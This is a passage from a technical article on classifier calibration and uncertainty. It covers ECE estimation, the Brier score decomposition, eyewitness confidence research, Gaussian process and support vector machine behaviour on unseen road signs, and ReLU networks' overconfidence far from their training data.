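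Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each one holds fewer answers and chance has more effect on the estimated ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier, whose true ECE is 0, gives 1,000 answers with confidences spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85. With 15 bins, these answers fall into two bins, and the estimated ECE averages about 0.014. With 100 bins, they fall into ten, and the estimate averages about 0.032. Chance differences between confidence and accuracy can't cancel out across bins, because the ECE uses their absolute values.

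Berta and colleagues measured the size of this bias using the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers. They generated new labels from a known relation between prediction and outcome, so they knew the true calibration error. The usual estimate with 15 equal bins was too high in 88% of the runs, and typically 1.33 times the true value. Many of these classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so chance affected the estimate more than it would for a classifier like E. The bias matters less if you only want to rank models, because an overestimate that they all share doesn't change their order.

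Published ECE values may also differ because of the formula used. Wenger and colleagues print a formula for their binned estimate that divides the sum of the differences by the number of bins, without weighting the bins. With 100 bins, this formula would give A an ECE of 0.003 instead of 0.10. The missing weights are probably a mistake in the text, because their definition of ECE averages over answers, but anyone who copies the formula will get much smaller values.

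### Why the confidence gap can't exceed the ECE

The confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so it can be computed without bins. It also follows from the two averages that describe the error profile, the confidence on errors (o) and the doubt on correct answers (u).

The wrong answers have an average confidence of o, and the correct ones have an average confidence of 1 − u. Weighting each group by its share of the answers gives

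average confidence = error rate × o + accuracy × (1 − u).

Subtracting accuracy from both sides leaves

confidence gap = error rate × o − accuracy × u.

For A, this is 0.2 × 0.87 − 0.8 × 0.1175 = 0.174 − 0.094 = 0.08. Confident errors increase the gap, and correct answers given with low confidence reduce it.

The second step is to calculate the same gap from the reliability diagram. At each confidence level you take confidence minus accuracy, keep the sign, and average over all the answers. A is too confident at 0.9 and not confident enough at 0.5, so the two parts are +0.09 and −0.01, which again add up to 0.08. The ECE adds the same parts without their signs to get 0.10. Parts with opposite signs partly cancel in the gap but not in the ECE, so the absolute value of the gap can't exceed the ECE. Wenger and colleagues prove this as their first theorem.

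| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate × o | 0.174 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.193 |
| Accuracy × u | 0.094 | 0.382 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.013 |
| Confidence gap | +0.08 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 | +0.18 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The calibration error equals the absolute value of the gap for every classifier except A, the only one that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. The binned estimate (ECE) is also never smaller than the absolute gap, because the two are equal with a single bin, and splitting a bin can raise the estimate but never lower it. A reported ECE below the absolute gap on the same test data therefore means there is a mistake in the calculation.

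The theorem also covers versions of ECE that give more weight to large differences. One takes the square root of the average squared difference, and another takes only the largest difference. For A, they give 0.103 and 0.20. Both versions are at least as large as the ordinary ECE, so the absolute gap can't exceed them either.

If a classifier is calibrated, its gap is zero, so error rate × o must equal accuracy × u. The ratio of o to u then equals the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, as Wenger and colleagues point out. At 80% accuracy, o must be four times u, as it is for C (0.65 and 0.1625) and D (0.80 and 0.20). Calibration fixes the ratio of the two averages but not their sizes, and smaller averages distinguish the introspective C from D.

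A classifier can have a gap of zero and still be miscalibrated. Suppose it gives 500 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 70% are right, and 500 at 0.7, of which 90% are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the gap is zero, but the ECE is 0.20. The classifier is also more confident on average when it is wrong (o = 0.85) than when it is right (1 − u = 0.7875).

### Separating the overconfident part from the underconfident part

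You can't tell the direction of the error from ECE alone either. B has a higher ECE than E, but B's scores are too low and E's are too high. Berta and colleagues split the calibration error into two parts. The overconfident part counts only the answers whose confidence is above the accuracy at that level, and the underconfident part only those whose confidence is below it. The overconfident and underconfident parts are 0.09 and 0.01 for A, 0 and 0.28 for B, and 0.18 and 0 for E.

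The overconfident and underconfident parts add up to the ECE, and the first minus the second is the confidence gap. So you can calculate both parts from the ECE and the gap. The overconfident part is half their sum, which for A is (0.10 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.09. But a biased estimate of ECE will bias both parts. For the calibrated classifier with 1,000 answers at confidences between 0.75 and 0.85, using 100 bins would on average give about 0.016 for each part, though the true value of both is zero.

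The estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, V-ECE, avoids this by never judging an answer with a rule that it helped to fit. It works in these steps:

1. Split the test data into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, fit a function that predicts the share of right answers from the classifier's output.
3. For each answer in the part set aside, check whether the function puts accuracy above or below the stated confidence.
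4. If it puts accuracy below, record confidence minus correctness. If it puts accuracy above, record correctness minus confidence.
5. Repeat for all five parts and average.

Correctness is 0 or 1, so a single recorded value is a poor estimate, but the average is close to the true ECE if the function usually picks the correct side. If it picks the wrong side for some group of answers, that group subtracts from the average and makes the estimate too low. With A, if the function picked the wrong side for the 50 answers at 0.5, their contribution would change from +0.01 to −0.01, and the estimate would be 0.08. The method therefore tends to understate calibration error, whereas bins tend to overstate it. In the test with two-class classifiers, the V-ECE estimate was typically 84% of the true error.

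To get the overconfident part, you keep the values from answers where the function puts accuracy below confidence, set the rest to zero, and average them all. Berta and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three known patterns: overconfidence, underconfidence, and a mixture. The method attributed the error to the correct side in the first two cases and split it evenly in the third. They didn't report the two parts for real classifiers, so it's unclear how well the split works on messier data. Some older estimators, despite their upward bias, ranked two-class models by calibration better than V-ECE did.

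Both parts differ from o and u. The overconfident part is 0 for both C and D, although their errors have an average confidence of 0.65 and 0.80, respectively.

### Calibrated classifiers still make confident errors

C gives 750 answers at 0.9, and 75 of them are wrong, which is exactly the number that calibration requires. If only 30 were wrong, C would be a better classifier, but its confidence would be too low for it to be calibrated. So a confident error on its own is no evidence of bad calibration. Errors at 0.9 would show overconfidence only if they made up more than one in ten answers, over enough answers to rule out chance.

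Calibration also doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. D has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Wenger and colleagues give a similar example, in which a classifier always returns 0.5 on a two-class problem with equally common classes and is right half the time. Anyone who knows a classifier's accuracy can achieve a low ECE by attaching that accuracy to every answer, as D does, so the ECE alone doesn't show whether the confidence scores are useful.

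E is the reverse, with an ECE of 0.18 but the same AUROC as C. Someone with labelled test data could turn E into C by replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.95 with 0.5. No such replacement can improve D, because it has only one score. E is therefore more useful than D to a user who can correct the scores first, but D is safer for one who has to use the scores as they are.

A recent example may resemble E. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained networks to mark shadows in aerial photographs of two American cities and tested them on a third. They report that the ranking of pixels by confidence held up in the new city even where calibration failed. Dropping pixels below a confidence cut-off chosen on the training cities lowered the error rate on shadows in the new city for all nine combinations of network and city, by about 20 percentage points on average. This is weaker evidence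 than it looks, because they used the probability of "shadow" as the confidence for pixels that really were shadow. If the network misses a shadow whenever that probability is below 0.5, as is usual, the misses always rank last, so dropping the lowest-ranked pixels is bound to lower the error rate.

Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. Wenger and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits and measured both after every pass through the training data. Accuracy on test images kept improving, but the calibration error began to rise after 20 passes.

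### The correlation in a calibrated classifier

In a calibrated classifier, the accuracy and the spread of the confidence scores determine the point-biserial correlation between correctness and confidence. The earlier formula used error and uncertainty instead, but the correlation is the same because both variables are reversed.

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. The covariance of confidence and correctness is the average of their product, minus the product of their averages. In a calibrated classifier, a share c of the answers at confidence c is right. Each right answer has a product of c × 1 and each wrong one has a product of zero, so the answers at that level have an average product of c × c. Over all answers, then, the average product is the average of confidence squared. The average correctness is the accuracy, which equals the average confidence. So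 the covariance is

average of confidence² − (average confidence)²,

and this is the variance of confidence. If s is the standard deviation of confidence and t is the standard deviation of correctness, then

r = s² / (s × t) = s / t.

Since correctness is always 0 or 1, t is √(accuracy × error rate). For C,

s = √(0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3²) = √0.03 ≈ 0.173,

t = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4,

r = 0.173 / 0.4 ≈ 0.433,

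as in the earlier table. The formula fails for E, which isn't calibrated. It would give 0.043, a tenth of the actual correlation, because E squeezes the same two groups of answers into a range one tenth as wide.

The error profile of a calibrated classifier follows from the same formula. The covariance also equals accuracy × error rate × (1 − o − u), because 1 − o − u is the difference in average confidence between correct and wrong answers. Dividing by t² gives 1 − o − u = r². Calibration also requires error rate × o = accuracy × u, and solving the two equations gives

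o = accuracy × (1 − r²),

u = error rate × (1 − r²).

For C, r² is 0.1875, which gives 0.8 × 0.8125 = 0.65 and 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.1625.

If two calibrated classifiers are equally accurate, the one whose confidence is more spread out has fewer confident errors on average, less doubt on its correct answers and a higher correlation. This involves no trade-off between o and u, whereas raising or lowering all of a classifier's scores does. Wenger and colleagues mention that forecasters call this spread sharpness or refinement. It is an advantage only if the scores are calibrated, since anyone can spread scores out at random.

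The formula also limits how high the correlation can go. A two-class classifier never has a confidence below 0.5. A calibrated one with 80% accuracy has the widest possible spread when it gives 60% of its answers a confidence of 1 and the other 40% a confidence of 0.5. All its errors then have a confidence of 0.5, which is the most introspective result possible. In this case s is 0.245, so r is 0.61. This moderate-looking correlation is the highest that a calibrated two-class classifier with 80% accuracy can achieve.

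### The same split in the Brier score

Weather forecasters faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but useless. Berta and colleagues trace the study of calibration to weather forecasting and cite a 1973 paper by Murphy, who introduced the split of the Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty.

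The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. Here the probability is the confidence and the outcome is correctness, though researchers also calculate it over all the classes. Lower is better, and

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The calibration error is the squared difference between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, averaged over the answers. It is the square of the root-mean-square version of ECE. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when accuracy varies a lot between levels. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy × the overall error rate, which is 0.16 for all five classifiers.

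| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (squared) | 0.0105 | 0.0825 | 0 | 0 | 0.0567 |
| Resolution | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.0300 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Brier score | 0.1700 | 0.2420 | 0.1300 | 0.1600 | 0.1867 |

C has the best Brier score, as expected. D comes second, ahead of A and E, even though its confidence scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. E loses more from bad calibration than it gains from resolution. If you use the Brier score to choose between classifiers, it helps to look at its calibration and resolution terms too, because bad calibration is often easier to repair than low resolution.

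In a calibrated classifier, accuracy at each confidence level equals confidence, so resolution equals the variance of confidence. Dividing resolution by uncertainty then gives r², the square of the correlation between confidence and correctness. For C, r² is 0.03 / 0.16 = 0.1875, so r is about 0.433.

Berta and colleagues base their estimator on a related fact. Replacing every confidence with the true accuracy at that level would lower the score by an amount equal to the calibration error. Doing this to E lowers its Brier score from 0.1867 to 0.13, so its calibration error is 0.0567. They cite a general result by Bröcker (2009) that the same reasoning works for other scores that reward honest probabilities.

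### The dispute over eyewitnesses

Psychologists who study eyewitnesses argued for years over whether confidence predicts accuracy, partly because they treated a correlation as if it measured calibration. In a typical experiment, people watch a staged or filmed crime and later see a lineup that may include the culprit. They pick someone or reject the lineup, then rate their confidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) report in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that researchers first analysed such data with the point-biserial correlation and generally found values between 0 and 0.20.

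In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty, citing the lack of correlation between certainty and accuracy. The American Psychological Association told a court in 2014 that average correlations mostly ranged from just above 0 to 0.29.

Juslin, Olsson and Winman had objected in 1996 that a low correlation is compatible with good calibration. The formula r = s / t shows why. Suppose half of a group of witnesses have a confidence of 0.7, the other half have 0.9, and both halves are calibrated. Then s is 0.1, t is 0.4 and the correlation is 0.25, well within the range that the association called weak. Yet 30% of the less confident witnesses are wrong and only 10% of the more confident ones, a difference that would surely matter to a juror.

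This is a strong objection to inferring bad calibration from a low correlation, but it doesn't show that real witnesses are calibrated. A low correlation could also come from witnesses like A, whose confidence is nearly unrelated to whether they are right. To tell which is the case, researchers have to measure accuracy at each confidence level. In the second phase that Wixted and Wells describe, researchers did this with calibration curves, also called reliability diagrams. More recent studies use confidence-accuracy characteristic analysis, which measures how often witnesses who identify a suspect are correct at each level of confidence.

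The recent method also drops answers that a court never has to weigh, because a jury mostly needs to know about witnesses who picked the suspect. The early correlations pooled those witnesses with ones who picked an innocent stand-in and ones who rejected the lineup. Pooling can mislead in the same way with a classifier. If background patches greatly outnumber traffic lights, a reliability diagram for all answers may look good even though the classifier's confidence in "traffic light" is far from how often that answer is correct.

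Wixted and Wells conclude from the experiments and from field studies with police departments that confidence and accuracy are strongly related, and that high-confidence identifications are very accurate, but only under what they call pristine conditions. The lineup must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out, and the witness must be told that the culprit may not be there. The officer running the lineup must not know who the suspect is, and must record the witness's confidence immediately. An earlier paper by Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, *Initial eyewitness confidence reliably predicts eyewitness identification accuracy*, had already defended the value of a witness's first statement of confidence.

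It matters when a witness's confidence is recorded, because it changes after the identification. In experiments, a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation. If it raised everyone's confidence equally, calibration would suffer but the order of the witnesses would stay the same, as with E. But accurate witnesses were less affected, so the two groups' confidence became more similar, and no adjustment of the scale can separate them again. Wixted and Wells give the case of Jennifer Thompson, who hesitated for almost five minutes over a set of photographs before saying that she thought Ronald Cotton was the man who had raped her. After encouragement from the police, she identified him confidently at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

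The psychological association's brief also cited direct evidence of bad calibration, which the point about correlations doesn't rebut. In one study, as many as 40% of the witnesses who identified someone were mistaken, even though they had said they were 90 to 100% confident. Wixted and Wells reply that such claims would be defensible if they referred only to flawed procedures or to confidence stated later. That leaves open how many real cases meet their conditions.

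The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes two responses on this point. Loftus and Greenspan found that American police commonly follow some of the conditions but not others, and asked what anyone can conclude when a lineup doesn't meet them all. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund answered that confidence can indicate accuracy even then, drawing on Wixted and Wells's analyses. All three had written the earlier paper with Wixted, so their response is not independent support. The case for trusting a confident witness after a flawed lineup also seems weaker because Wixted and Wells found that unfair lineups seriously reduce the accuracy of confident identifications.

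The field has moved towards using both kinds of check. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) argue that the older measures misled researchers about reforms and made confidence look less useful than it is. They recommend calibration together with ROC analysis, the method behind AUROC. Some confident witnesses are wrong even when results on both are good. *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory* (2013) warns that such errors happen under favourable conditions too, and recommends treating eyewitness testimony as only one fallible sign of guilt. When a perfectly calibrated witness reports a confidence of 0.9, they are wrong one time in ten, which is too often to convict someone on that evidence alone.

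## Testing which classifiers are confident when wrong

A high AUROC or a low calibration error on test data shows only that a classifier does well on similar inputs. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, but a classifier in use also receives inputs from other sources. A classifier in a car, for example, may encounter weather that no training photograph shows, or a sign that belongs to none of its classes. Grimmett and colleagues argue that robots face such inputs routinely, because no training set fully represents the changing world they work in.

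In shifted data, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, for example because of fog or a new camera. Every image still has a right answer, so you can draw both histograms of the error profile as before. But when an object comes from an unseen class, every answer the classifier can pick is wrong, and the best it can do is give a low confidence.

### Five road signs absent from training

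In the journal version of their study, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell apart two German road signs, "stop" and "lorries prohibited", using 200 photographs of each. The classifiers received each photograph as a list of 200 numbers instead of pixels. Each number measured how well a small patch from a dictionary matched the photograph at a certain place. On another 200 photographs of each sign, all seven classifiers had perfect precision and recall and were confident.

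So the familiar signs gave no reason to prefer any of the seven classifiers. The researchers then showed each classifier 200 photographs of each of five other signs: roadworks ahead, keep left, right ahead, yield and a speed limit of 70 km/h. They repeated the experiment 40 times, with a new dictionary and newly sampled training and test photographs each time.

Three of the classifiers were Gaussian process classifiers. One of these, the Informative Vector Machine, saves time by using only 40% of the training cases. The table gives the average normalised entropy, where 1 means the classifier assigns both classes equal probability. The last column is the average over the five signs.

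| Classifier | Lowest sign | Highest sign | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative Vector Machine | 0.539 | 0.931 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process, curved boundary | 0.546 | 0.934 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process, straight boundary | 0.569 | 0.925 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 0.394 | 0.904 | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.407 | 0.641 | 0.51 |
| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 0.177 | 0.705 | 0.47 |
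| LogitBoost | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.02 |

LogitBoost was by far the worst. It assigned each unseen sign to one of its two training classes with almost complete certainty. With two classes, an entropy of 0.059 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.993, and 0.008 to about 0.999. The Gaussian processes did much better, but they were still fairly confident about some signs. An entropy of 0.93 corresponds to a confidence of 0.65, but 0.54 corresponds to 0.88, which is high for an answer that can't be right.

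The paper reports standard errors of up to 0.239 for these averages, but the standard error for an average of 40 values between 0 and 1 can't exceed about 0.08. The reported figures are probably standard deviations between runs. If so, the averages are more precise than they look, but single runs vary a lot. On one sign, the Informative Vector Machine averaged 0.579 and the support vector machine with a curved boundary 0.488, with standard deviations of 0.133 and 0.111. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, an engineer who trains one of each would get the opposite result, with the support vector machine more uncertain, about 30% of the time.

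The first version of the experiment, which Grimmett and colleagues ran in 2013, also gave a less clear result. They used five of these classifiers, 400 training photographs of each sign and ten repetitions. On one unseen sign, the Gaussian process with a curved boundary had almost the same entropy as the matching support vector machine (0.259 and 0.255). The Gaussian process with a straight boundary was more confident than that support vector machine on three of the five signs.

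It isn't clear why the gap was larger in the later version, which differed in several details. It may be because that version used half as many training photographs. Grimmett and colleagues noticed that the Informative Vector Machine became more confident, both when right and when wrong, as it used a larger share of its training cases. If the same holds for the other classifiers, collecting more examples of familiar signs could make them more confident about unfamiliar ones.

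### Doubt without discrimination

Every answer on an unseen sign is wrong, so the test measures only how uncertain a classifier is when it is wrong. A program that returned 0.5 for every photograph would get a perfect entropy of 1. All seven classifiers were confident on the two familiar signs, which partly rules out the possibility that they were uncertain about everything.

To measure discrimination, you would calculate how often a classifier gives a higher confidence to a photograph of a familiar sign than to one of an unseen sign. This is an AUROC again, with "familiar" and "unseen" in place of "correct" and "wrong". LogitBoost might do better on it than its entropies suggest. If it gave familiar signs a confidence of 0.9999 and unseen ones 0.995, a cut-off between the two would separate them perfectly, just as a cut-off at 0.97 makes classifier E as useful as C. But you would need some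 photographs of unseen signs to choose that cut-off.

Calibration isn't a fair standard here either. Accuracy on an unseen class is zero, so the gap between confidence and accuracy equals the average confidence, which is at least 0.5 for a classifier trained on two classes but could in principle fall to 0.01 for one trained on 100. Adding unseen classes to a test therefore raises the ECE by an amount that depends partly on the number of classes the classifier was trained on.

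### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

A detector looks for one kind of object and labels everything else "background". The background class is supposed to cover every other object, so in principle a detector has no unseen classes, but in practice no collection of background patches is that complete. Grimmett and colleagues tested the same seven classifiers on traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians, and cars in a German city. They kept the training sets small, at 200 or 250 images of the object and 500 of background, partly to produce enough errors to study. The test sets had 3,500, 24,000 and 7,000 images, respectively. The table gives precision, then recall, for four of the classifiers.

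| Classifier | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative Vector Machine | 0.995, 0.916 | 0.953, 0.872 | 0.868, 0.725 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.996, 0.920 | 0.959, 0.869 | 0.836, 0.749 |
| LogitBoost | 0.978, 0.908 | 0.961, 0.794 | 0.826, 0.681 |
| Random forest | 1.000, 0.897 | 0.984, 0.598 | 0.894, 0.551 |

The support vector machines and LogitBoost gave more of their correct answers with high confidence than the Gaussian processes did, but they were also more confident in their errors. The Gaussian processes' lower confidence on errors (o) therefore came with more doubt on correct answers (u). Grimmett and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile.

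The random forest is the clearest case of underconfidence. Its probabilities were rarely far from 0.5, but its precision and recall on traffic lights imply that it was right on about 97% of the images. On pedestrians it was also less accurate than the other classifiers. It missed about 3,200 of the 8,000 people in the test set and was right on about 86% of the images, compared with 94% for the Informative Vector Machine.

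The later correction to the paper weakens the original claim. According to the correction, the Gaussian processes were only slightly more introspective than the support vector machines, and the difference was too small to improve decisions consistently in an experiment that assigned penalties to errors. The ranking of classifier types still holds, with LogitBoost the most overconfident, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that a Gaussian process is safe because of its type.

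### One boundary or an average over many

Grimmett and colleagues attribute the difference to how each type of classifier uses its training data. Many boundaries can separate the two classes about equally well, but support vector machines and boosting each use only one, as if it were certainly right. A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest margin to the nearest training cases on both sides. Boosting builds its boundary by adding up many simple rules, giving more weight to cases that earlier rules handled badly.

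A Gaussian process classifier keeps all the boundaries of a given family, weights each by how well it fits the training data, and averages their predictions. Close to the training data, the plausible boundaries agree because they all have to separate the same cases. Further away, the data no longer constrain them, so they diverge, and some put an unfamiliar object in one class while others put it in the other. The average of these conflicting predictions is closer to 0.5 than most of the individual predictions are.

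The effect is easiest to see in a formula. A boundary gives each case a score, which is positive on one side, negative on the other and larger further away. A curve then converts the score to a probability. If the scores from all the plausible boundaries have mean m and variance v, then for one common choice of curve the averaged probability is

p = Φ(m / √(1 + v)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A classifier with a single boundary ignores v and uses Φ(m).

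Suppose the boundaries are straight, and that at distance t from the training data the scores have a mean of 2t and a standard deviation of 1.5t. At t = 1, the single boundary gives a probability of Φ(2) ≈ 0.98, and the average gives Φ(2 / √3.25) ≈ 0.87. At t = 10, the single boundary gives practically 1, but the average gives only 0.91. The average can't go any higher because the mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 1.33.

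With straight boundaries, averaging doesn't make a classifier more uncertain about cases farther from its training data. In the example, its confidence still rises with distance but stops short of certainty. To become more uncertain with distance, the classifier also needs a suitable kernel, the function that measures how similar two cases are. The curved boundaries in these experiments use a kernel that falls towards zero as cases get farther apart. Far from all the training cases, the Gaussian process's mean score therefore returns to its starting value, normally zero, and its probability returns to 0.5.

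A support vector machine with the same kernel behaves differently. Its score is a weighted sum of similarities to training cases, plus a constant offset. Far from the training cases, the similarities vanish and Platt's method converts the remaining offset to a fixed probability, which need not be 0.5. This fits the 2013 results, in which the support vector machine with a curved boundary had an average entropy between 0.255 and 0.335 on each of the five unseen signs. On roadworks signs and most of the others, it gave almost every photograph the same value. An entropy of 0.31 corresponds to a confidence of 0.94, so the offset seems to have produced the same high confidence for most unfamiliar signs. This explanation is inferred from the formula, whereas Grimmett and colleagues attribute the narrow range to probabilities that change only slowly far from the boundary.

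The random forest partially tests this argument. Each of its 500 trees is trained on a random part of the data, so the forest also averages over many boundaries, but it counts each tree equally however well the tree fits. The forest was about as uncertain on the unseen signs as the Gaussian processes, which is consistent with the argument. But it was also uncertain on familiar pedestrians and cars, where the plausible boundaries ought to give the same label. Averaging can therefore also make a classifier uncertain where it should be confident. Grimmett and colleagues suggest that weighting the trees more carefully might help.

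### Doubts about the explanation

The argument relies on unfamiliar objects lying far from the training data, which Grimmett and colleagues admit is not guaranteed. Distance depends on the kernel, which may place a new class beside a familiar one. The classifiers were generally most confident about the 70 km/h sign, probably because it looks like the "lorries prohibited" sign, which is also round with a red border. Averaging over plausible boundaries doesn't help with such a sign, because the boundaries agree about it. Grimmett and colleagues even question whether distance under a kernel is a sensible basis for uncertainty.

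They expected introspection to depend on the type of classifier, and their results mostly agree, but they also found that changing a classifier's kernel or its settings can change its behaviour greatly. The software may matter too. The Informative Vector Machine discards most of its training cases, so if anything it should measure distance less accurately than the full Gaussian process. It still did better in many cases, which they attribute to the two programs coming from different libraries with different fitting procedures.

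Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had offered a competing explanation in 2005, after comparing the probabilities of many types of classifier. They traced poor probabilities to training methods that maximise the margin, not to the use of a single boundary. As Grimmett and colleagues summarise the results, random forests gave fairly good probabilities without correction, although they tended to be underconfident, and support vector machines gave good ones after correction with labelled data.

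Both explanations can be right, because they concern different inputs. A correction fitted to labelled cases can fix the scale of the scores on similar cases, but it contains no information about how the classifier will treat a sign unlike any of them. The support vector machines tested on road signs already had such a correction, Platt's method, and were still more confident than the Gaussian processes.

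### Neural networks far from their training data

Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which usually predict from a single set of fitted weights, without averaging over several. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Between layers, many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

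Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain far from their training data. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.
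2. If you take an input and multiply it by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there.
3. In that region the differences between the scores grow in proportion to α, so softmax gives one class a probability that approaches 1.

For example, suppose two classes have scores that differ by 0.1α in the last region. The confidence is then 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The result requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in the region. The authors find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. The result holds for almost every starting input, whatever the input shows.

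They contrast this with an older design, the radial basis function network, whose scores are weighted sums of similarities to the training cases. For k classes, its probabilities all come within ε of 1/k once the squared distance to the nearest training case reaches

(1/γ) × log(a / log(1 + kε)).

Here γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, a = 100 and ε = 0.01, the confidence is at most 0.11 once the squared distance reaches about 7/γ. This network has a single set of weights, so a classifier can be unsure far from the data without averaging. Unlike the support vector machine with a curved boundary, it has no offset, so all its scores go to zero far from the data.

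*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives ordinary networks an extra class, which takes over the probability far from the training data. It proves that these networks can't have arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes there.

The theorem about ReLU networks has a limit of its own. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so nobody can move an image infinitely far away. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured the confidence of trained networks on real images from other collections and on smoothed random noise:

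| Trained on | Its own test images | Other collections | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.46 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.61 |

The networks' confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but still far above the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes or 0.01 for a hundred. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, confidence partly distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.87. But this network classifies animals and vehicles, and its average confidence of 0.8 on house numbers would mislead anyone who read it as a probability.

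The researchers also looked directly for the effect described in the theorem. They multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the network reached a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and between 8 and 28 for the other three. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers moved those values back into it. This limit keeps confidence from rising indefinitely, but at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

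Results on noise depend heavily on the network and the type of noise, and a good result on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of how a network will do on another. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, also trained a network on handwritten digits, which classified 99.65% of the test digits correctly. Its AUROC between correctly classified digits and random noise was only 0.21 or 0.24, depending on the type of noise, which means it was more confident about the noise in more than three quarters of digit-noise pairs. When CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the noise, the same network had an AUROC of 0.98. The digit network of Hein and colleagues, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.998 on their smoothed noise.

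Aigrain and Detyniecki found that softmax is part of the problem. Their network gave unfamiliar images lower scores overall than digits it read correctly, but softmax uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 10 and 5 give the same confidence, 0.993, as scores of 3 and −2. The confidence therefore leaves out information in the scores that is useful for recognizing unfamiliar images.

Feng, Durner and colleagues, including Triebel of the Oxford group, applied the argument about averaging to neural networks in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). They trained networks on photographs of household objects in 51 classes and tested them on new objects from the same classes and on objects from unseen classes. They compared an ordinary network with two that average predictions made with 50 random variations of the fitted weights.

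Averaging raised the AUROC for separating correct answers from ordinary errors only a little, from 0.750 to 0.775 with one method and 0.779 with the other. For separating correct answers from unseen objects, the AUROC rose from 0.664 to about 0.78 with both. This is what we would expect if the plausible networks disagree mainly on inputs far from the training data. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of averaging, because the averaging networks also had three extra layers and the researchers chose the best of three uncertainty measures for the published figures. Even with averaging, when a correct answer was paired with an unseen object, the unseen object had the lower uncertainty more than a fifth of the time.

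### Image models since 2017

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that networks such as ResNet gave confidences well above their accuracy. This was the main source of the view, standard for several years, that modern networks are overconfident even on familiar images. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues reported that newer designs were more accurate and better calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less on shifted data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) describe both findings in *Beyond Overconfidence* and test whether the improvement has continued.

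On ImageNet, three older models (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) were overconfident on average, while three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Contrary to what Minderer and colleagues had found, higher accuracy came with worse calibration, because the newer models had overcorrected into underconfidence.

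An underconfident average doesn't amount to an underconfident profile. The earlier formula for the confidence gap (error rate × o − accuracy × u) shows how much remains open. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every level, its gap was −0.094, so

0.138 × o − 0.862 × u = −0.094.

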